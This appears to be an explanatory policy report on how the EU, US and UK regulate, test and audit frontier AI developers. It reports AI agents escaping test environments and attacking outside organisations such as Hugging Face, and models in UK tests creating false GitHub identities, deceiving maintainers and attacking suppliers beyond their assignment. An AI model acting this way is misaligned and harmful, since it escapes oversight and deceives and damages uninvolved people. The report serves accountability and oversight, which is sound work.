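OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked other organisations during tests, and the companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service, but this exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions". The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

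Lawyers cited by Constantin read the exemption narrowly, so that a developer testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act to break. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The break-out from OpenAI's test environment was an accident, so calling it a real-world trial stretches the definition.

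A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the AI Act's rules do not apply during the testing phase. But the official said the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

The wording of Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 55 binds only providers of models on the market, so it covers the development of those models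 but not of a model that may never be sold.

If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, as the official holds, a company has no duty to secure its test environment until that security has failed. A duty that covered testing from the start would do more to prevent escapes, but it is hard to find in the text of the exemption.

The Commission may be able to avoid the question in OpenAI's case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's case will probably depend on which of its models were on the EU market when each attack happened. Effects inside the EU would help the Commission in both cases, which is presumably why it asked whether the breaches had affected European organisations.

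Timing is also an obstacle to a fine, because many of the known incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued into August or misleading answers to its own requests. If it imposes a fine, the Court of Justice may have to decide the Act's scope.

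### When a fine is large enough to deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earned an extra $30 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing its model a month early, the EU could fine it up to 3% of revenue, or $600 million. California could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

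| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $600 million | $1 million per violation |
| Share of annual revenue | 3% | 0.005% |
| Chance of paying the maximum at which a $30 million gain is cancelled out | 5% | None, for a single violation |

In California, the developer would still gain $29 million even if it were certain to be fined. The state would have to count more than 30 separate violations before the developer lost money. Unlike SB 53's fines, the EU's €15 million alternative also applies to a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue.

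These are maximum fines, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If the fine for the same developer were only $100 million, the chance of paying it would have to exceed 30% to deter a breach.

That chance depends heavily on information that the company holds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the Commission learns of the skipped assessment, a 50% chance that it can then prove the breach, and a 50% chance that the fine survives in court. The combined chance is 5%, so the expected fine is $30 million, equal to the gain. If the company halves the chance of discovery by keeping poor records, the expected fine drops to $15 million and the breach becomes profitable. The Commission cannot make up the difference by doubling the fine, which is already at the legal maximum.

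A legal demand for information should raise the chance of discovery, but only if the company answers honestly. For example, an honest answer might reveal a breach that carries a fine of $200 million. If the company lies and the Commission finds out, the company pays that fine plus another $200 million for the lie. Lying costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the Commission halved the fine for companies that admitted a breach, honesty would cost less once that chance passed 25%.

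The Commission can make lying riskier by checking a company's answers against victims' records, whistleblowers' accounts and its own evaluation of the model. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office if its developer breaks the rules. None of these sources helps much with an escape that neither outsiders nor the company noticed, and the company's honest answers wouldn't reveal it either.

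Losing the EU market could cost a large developer more than any fine. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it about $333 million a month, exceeding the maximum fine within two months. But a ban would also cut off European businesses that rely on those models, so the company might doubt that the Commission would impose one.

### Investigations under general laws

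Authorities can investigate AI developers under older laws even where no AI-specific law exists. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and testimony during an investigation, and can order companies to file special reports even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC has not announced any findings.

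The FTC's powers do not depend on a compute threshold and have no exemption for research. Its power to punish is weaker, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. A deception case also requires a misleading statement or omission, so the FTC has fewer grounds for a case against a developer that makes few specific claims about safety.

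Congress can investigate too. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and question executives in public, and anyone who knowingly lies to them can face prosecution. Committees can publish what they learn, but they cannot fine a company for unsafe practices or order it to change those practices.

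General laws are also useful in Europe. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. That law allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for model providers. However, it governs online platforms, so the Commission could use it against images circulating on X but not against a developer whose model escapes from a laboratory.

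## Government testing of AI models

Officials who test a model themselves don't have to trust the developer's reported results, but they still need the developer to give them access to the model. The European Commission now has the legal power to demand access. The British and American testing bodies, which started earlier, rely on agreements that a developer is free to refuse.

### How a test works

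Before a developer shares an unreleased model, it agrees on terms with the testers. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists what these terms should cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, the risk that an insider leaks the model, and protection of the developer's intellectual property.

The most basic form of access is the interface that customers use. Testers can see how the model and its safeguards work together, but the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. If a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but its safeguards block half of all requests, testers would record about 30 successes and underestimate what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards would give them the true figure. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding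 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards for this reason. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

Internal documents and conversations with the developer's engineers help testers interpret their results. An engineer may know, for example, that a low score came from a badly configured tool.

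The time available for testing varies, and the June order allows up to 30 days. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. A long hacking task can take a model more than a day, and testers have to repeat it to learn how often the model succeeds. Testers have more time if they receive an early version, but the company may change the model before release. Waiting for the finished version lets them test what customers will get, but leaves the company little time to fix the problems they find.

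The UK AI Security Institute's first published results came from tests of publicly available models in April 2024. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can use the same methods, but only on models they can access.

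The developer usually sees the findings before the public does, so that it can fix problems. The public first learned of the British results for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's system card, 25 days before the institute published its own report on 28 September. Until then, anyone deciding whether to use Astra could see only the government findings that OpenAI had chosen to print.

### The British and American testers

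The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. No Act of Parliament gives it powers over developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator".

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) has also found the institute hard to reach. It complained in a letter of 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite for almost two months.

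The Biden administration created the American counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The new body signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as MeriTalk reports, renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

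CAISI has since become less stable and less open. It has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials there now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings, while others think that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. It is difficult for outsiders to tell who is right because the findings are unpublished.

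| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Publication in 2026 | Several reports on named models | Had stopped by August |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, though the Department of Commerce has used export controls |

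### What the US framework requires

Under the June order, federal officials must build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners.

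All of this is voluntary for developers. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for a new model. It sets no penalty for a company that declines to take part. The binding directives it mentions apply to federal agencies, which must strengthen their own computer systems.

The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI has a wider remit but a smaller role in this process, since the order requires only consultation with its parent body. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on those CAISI has already done.

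Officials completed the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that they had not released it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents using press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It appears to leave out models with published weights, including the Chinese models that most worry Washington. During the review, the company's own employees may have only limited access to the model. If the reports are accurate, this would be one of the few checks on internal deployment anywhere.

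Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend than keeping the test questions secret, because a company needs to know whether the framework applies to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The government can still take a model off the market by other means, and it did so ten days after the order. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The department used export controls, citing a security concern that officials later described as a narrow way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so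 it disabled both models worldwide within hours. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), US senators criticised the eighteen days of private negotiation that followed.

Companies deciding whether to volunteer a model now know that the government has this power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". His description goes further than the text of the order, but the incident makes it harder to treat later cooperation as purely voluntary. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

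### Three UK tests from 2026

In April, the UK institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. It tested the model on a cyber range, an artificial company network built for practising attacks. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

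Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate, and are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. No staff were trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what the model could do to a weakly defended network.

Anthropic had tested the model's hacking skills itself. The institute tests models from competing companies on the same range, so its results can be compared across developers. A government can use these results to see how quickly the whole industry is advancing, which it could not learn from one developer's system card.

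In the second test, in July, the institute ran Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 122 times in total, with live internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on GitHub, deceived software maintainers there and sent misleading emails. Nolan reports that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. One bad run could therefore produce several actions, so the 17-to-2 split is a poor measure of how much more often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

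The UK institute deliberately gave the models internet access, whereas Anthropic did so by mistake when it misconfigured its tests. A configuration error therefore can't explain what the models did in the institute's tests, and the institute's researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets.

The test also exposed outsiders to a risk they had not agreed to. Government testers, like companies, can lose control of a model. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner.

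The September report on Astra used a full simulation, so the model could not reach real victims. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is the clearest case of a government test changing the impression given by a developer's own results. OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks had found that serious misbehaviour was less common in Astra than in its predecessor, while the British simulation found more than four times as much of one dangerous kind. Both results can be correct, since ordinary coding gives a model few reasons to attack a supplier. The institute's warning about evaluation awareness still applies, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real suppliers. But a buyer who read only the coding result would not have known that Astra could be worse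 than its predecessor in some settings.

### When developers withhold a model

All three tests depended on companies choosing to cooperate. The companies get free expert testing and a finding they can cite to customers. The institute sees a model before criminals do, often in a form that customers can't buy. This exchange worked well enough that a refusal in September 2026 made news.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a *Financial Times* report that this was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. The institute later confirmed the main point in a letter, saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

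On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An unnamed American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1.

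A reasonable argument for the American position is that a model able to find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. The same danger gives Britain a reason to want the model early, because its hospitals and banks also need time to fix their software.

Access had returned by 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all. Google had announced Argon on 30 September, so his statement does not show that the institute received it before launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the Trump administration had blocked access for all foreign testing bodies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,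 minister says*, however, notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The publicly documented cases involve a refusal and a delay. A company that shortened a test or supplied a weaker version of its model would be much harder to catch, because only the company and the testers would know. Testers who wanted access to the next model would have a reason to keep quiet.

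### Should the UK institute have legal powers?

The Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026, two months after the Mythos 5.1 refusal. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee believes voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* in 2024 that statutory powers should replace the voluntary approach.

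A law could set the terms that companies now negotiate. It might require a developer to give the institute the version of a model it plans to release, with and without safeguards, at least 30 days before launch. The institute could then criticise a company without worrying about losing access to its next model.

The main argument against compelling companies to provide access to their models is that a company can obey the law and still be much less helpful than it would be voluntarily. It could deliver the model on the last permitted day and send every question to its lawyers. The institute's staff learn a lot from engineers who talk freely, and those engineers may say less if their remarks could lead to an order against their employer. This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it because the EU's power to compel access is only a few months old.

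How much cooperation the UK would lose probably depends on who holds the power. The campaign group ControlAI proposed turning the institute into the regulator. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would supply technical evidence. The committee's version is better for the testers because they would not have to punish the companies they work with. But it would not remove the problem, because companies would know that the testers' findings could reach the regulator.

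The refusal in September weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though it had no powers that Anthropic could resent. But a British law might not have secured access either. The committee notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there. A company facing a British order to share a model and an American order to withhold it would probably obey its own government.

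A statutory power would be more useful in ordinary disputes, when a company wants British customers but would prefer a shorter test. Even then, the size of Britain's market limits its leverage, and a developer might respond by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

There is also disagreement about when to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but points out that safety standards are still at an early stage and mentions temporary powers for ministers as one option. In July, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach and that the AI Security Institute already received recent models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but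 Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that there was still no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

When the US government holds back a model, Britain's best way to get access is probably through an agreement with the US government. The two governments signed one in April 2024, in which their institutes promised to test models jointly and share access to them, but it did not prevent the request of September 2026. Other countries have the same difficulty. After the June restrictions on Mythos, delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul and called for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

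## Outside auditors

Government testers mostly examine models, but many of the failures of 2026 were mistakes by the companies, which configured tests badly and missed what hundreds of agents were doing. An outside auditor can examine both the models and the companies. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information.

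When a developer claims that its monitoring would stop an agent from leaving a test environment, an auditor has to establish whether the claim is true. This could mean staging escapes to see if the monitor detects them, and finding out whether anybody responds to an alarm at night. A capability test shows only whether the model can get out. A compliance check shows only whether the company has installed the monitor it promised in its safety plan, so a company can pass with a monitor that doesn't work.

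Outsiders have already tested some developers' safeguards. In March 2026, an employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never put on sale. Auditors would need to interview staff and see the model's internals, the training process, governance records and how the company divides its computing power. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

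The four levels of assurance indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on what the company says and looks at risks across the organisation. A clean report would therefore be more reliable at AAL-2 than at AAL-1. A report should also state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change, because a company can alter a model within days of the auditor's visit.

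Most outside assessments still use only public information and products. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under a private contract, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

Some of the people who wrote this proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess models, so they would benefit from it. That is a reason for caution about their call for more auditing. Their low opinion of current practice is easier to accept because it is partly a criticism of their own work.

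### What Illinois, California and the White House ask for

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

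The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. According to a guide by Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments, the Illinois law gives the developer 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $3 million per violation.

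The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, in the words of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Since the Act leaves most of the safety plan's content to the developer, this is closer to a compliance check than to the audit Brundage and colleagues have in mind. A developer that promised only "appropriate testing where warranted" could get a clean report without doing much testing. The assessment of internal controls may reveal more, because an auditor could find that the company cannot reliably tell whether it follows its own plan. Illinois will also learn whether a company's account matches its records, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot check.

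California's SB 813 would make outside verification voluntary but reward it. In the version before the legislature in April 2026, a state commission would license private "independent verification organizations", and a developer verified by one of them would get some legal protection if it were later sued. The developer would presumably choose and pay the verifier, and a developer that failed would lose only the legal protection. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them.

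President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives the full title of the one-page document as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The press used two names for the accord, which made it look like two agreements.

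The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's wording. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It also agrees to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess the same controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

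On paper, the accord sets auditors a better task than Illinois does, because they have to assess whether the controls work. But each company chooses its own auditor, nobody has to publish anything, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. The Federal Trade Commission might have a deception case against a company that advertised an audit and never commissioned one, but it would struggle to sue over a weak audit.

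On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will write those standards themselves, and the auditors may start work a month before the standards are due.

### Evaluators inside the companies

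Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access similar to the companies' own risk teams. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" as well.

The negotiations were harder than the announcements suggested. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

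Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may dispute the redactions in public without revealing the removed material.

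Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. That may be true, but it also means Anthropic decides, by judging an evaluator's work, when that evaluator can criticise it freely.

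METR had published an unfavourable review of Anthropic before these terms existed. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to non-public material, reviewed it again to account for changes Anthropic planned to make, and published both reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* still finds that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

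OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is running two assessments that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug them during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks more like consulting than auditing.

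OpenAI keeps much more control over its assessors than Anthropic does over METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of an assessor's team and can choose which employees they speak to. It may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. An employee with a safety complaint is unlikely to pursue it on those terms. No assessor can read the company's internal messages.

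OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

| Arrangement | Who picks and who pays | What the auditor examines | What becomes public | After a bad result |
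|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer does both | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | The developer does both | Whether the company's controls work | Nothing required | A board committee oversees repairs; no penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic picks; METR takes no fee | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Bad publicity |
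| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI picks; METR takes no fee | A different subject for each assessor | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Bad publicity |

### When the audited company pays

An auditor whom the client chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client happy. US accounting firms had this conflict of interest for decades, and until 2002 they largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both companies collapsed soon afterwards.

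Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their own auditors, but independent directors on the audit committee now hire and oversee them instead of managers. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. Managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor checks that assessment. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine or bar them.

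Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. In a 2016 study, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain these results. The PCAOB still found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, although it picks many of them because they look risky.

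Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues for similar rules on the safety controls of AI companies that sell shares to the public, in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times). Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

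Better evidence on the choice and payment of auditors comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the existing one.

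Under the new system, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking a limit. Plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the incentives mattered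 more than the auditors' character.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the repeat visits. The repeat visits may also be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model is aligned. Repeat checks would still work for simpler factual claims, such as whether a company ran a test or had a safeguard switched on.

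The conflict of interest could be worse in frontier AI than in accounting. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet that was enough to compromise the people who handled the account. A specialist AI auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one. An auditor also risks losing clients to a competitor that promises a quicker, gentler audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

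Some evaluators have financial ties to developers beyond their fees. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture also each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership to expand independent assessment. The money could help train auditors, whom the industry badly needs. But a rule like the one in Illinois, which bars any financial interest beyond the fee, might disqualify Faculty from auditing Anthropic.

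METR avoids the payment problem because it is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its evaluations. But it still needs companies to give it access. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they got a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from allowing future investigations had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Duflo and her colleagues could send an auditor to a plant even if its owner disliked the last report, but nobody can do that at OpenAI or Anthropic.

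Working inside the company puts social pressure on auditors. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk, go for drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise their friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the auditors every year or so would reduce the risk but lose some of what they had learned.

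### Licensed private regulators

Governments could keep the speed of private auditors without leaving companies in charge by making the auditors answer to the state. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and any that missed the government's targets would lose their licence.

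Competition could also reward lenient private regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this, so the government must be able to tell when a private regulator is failing.

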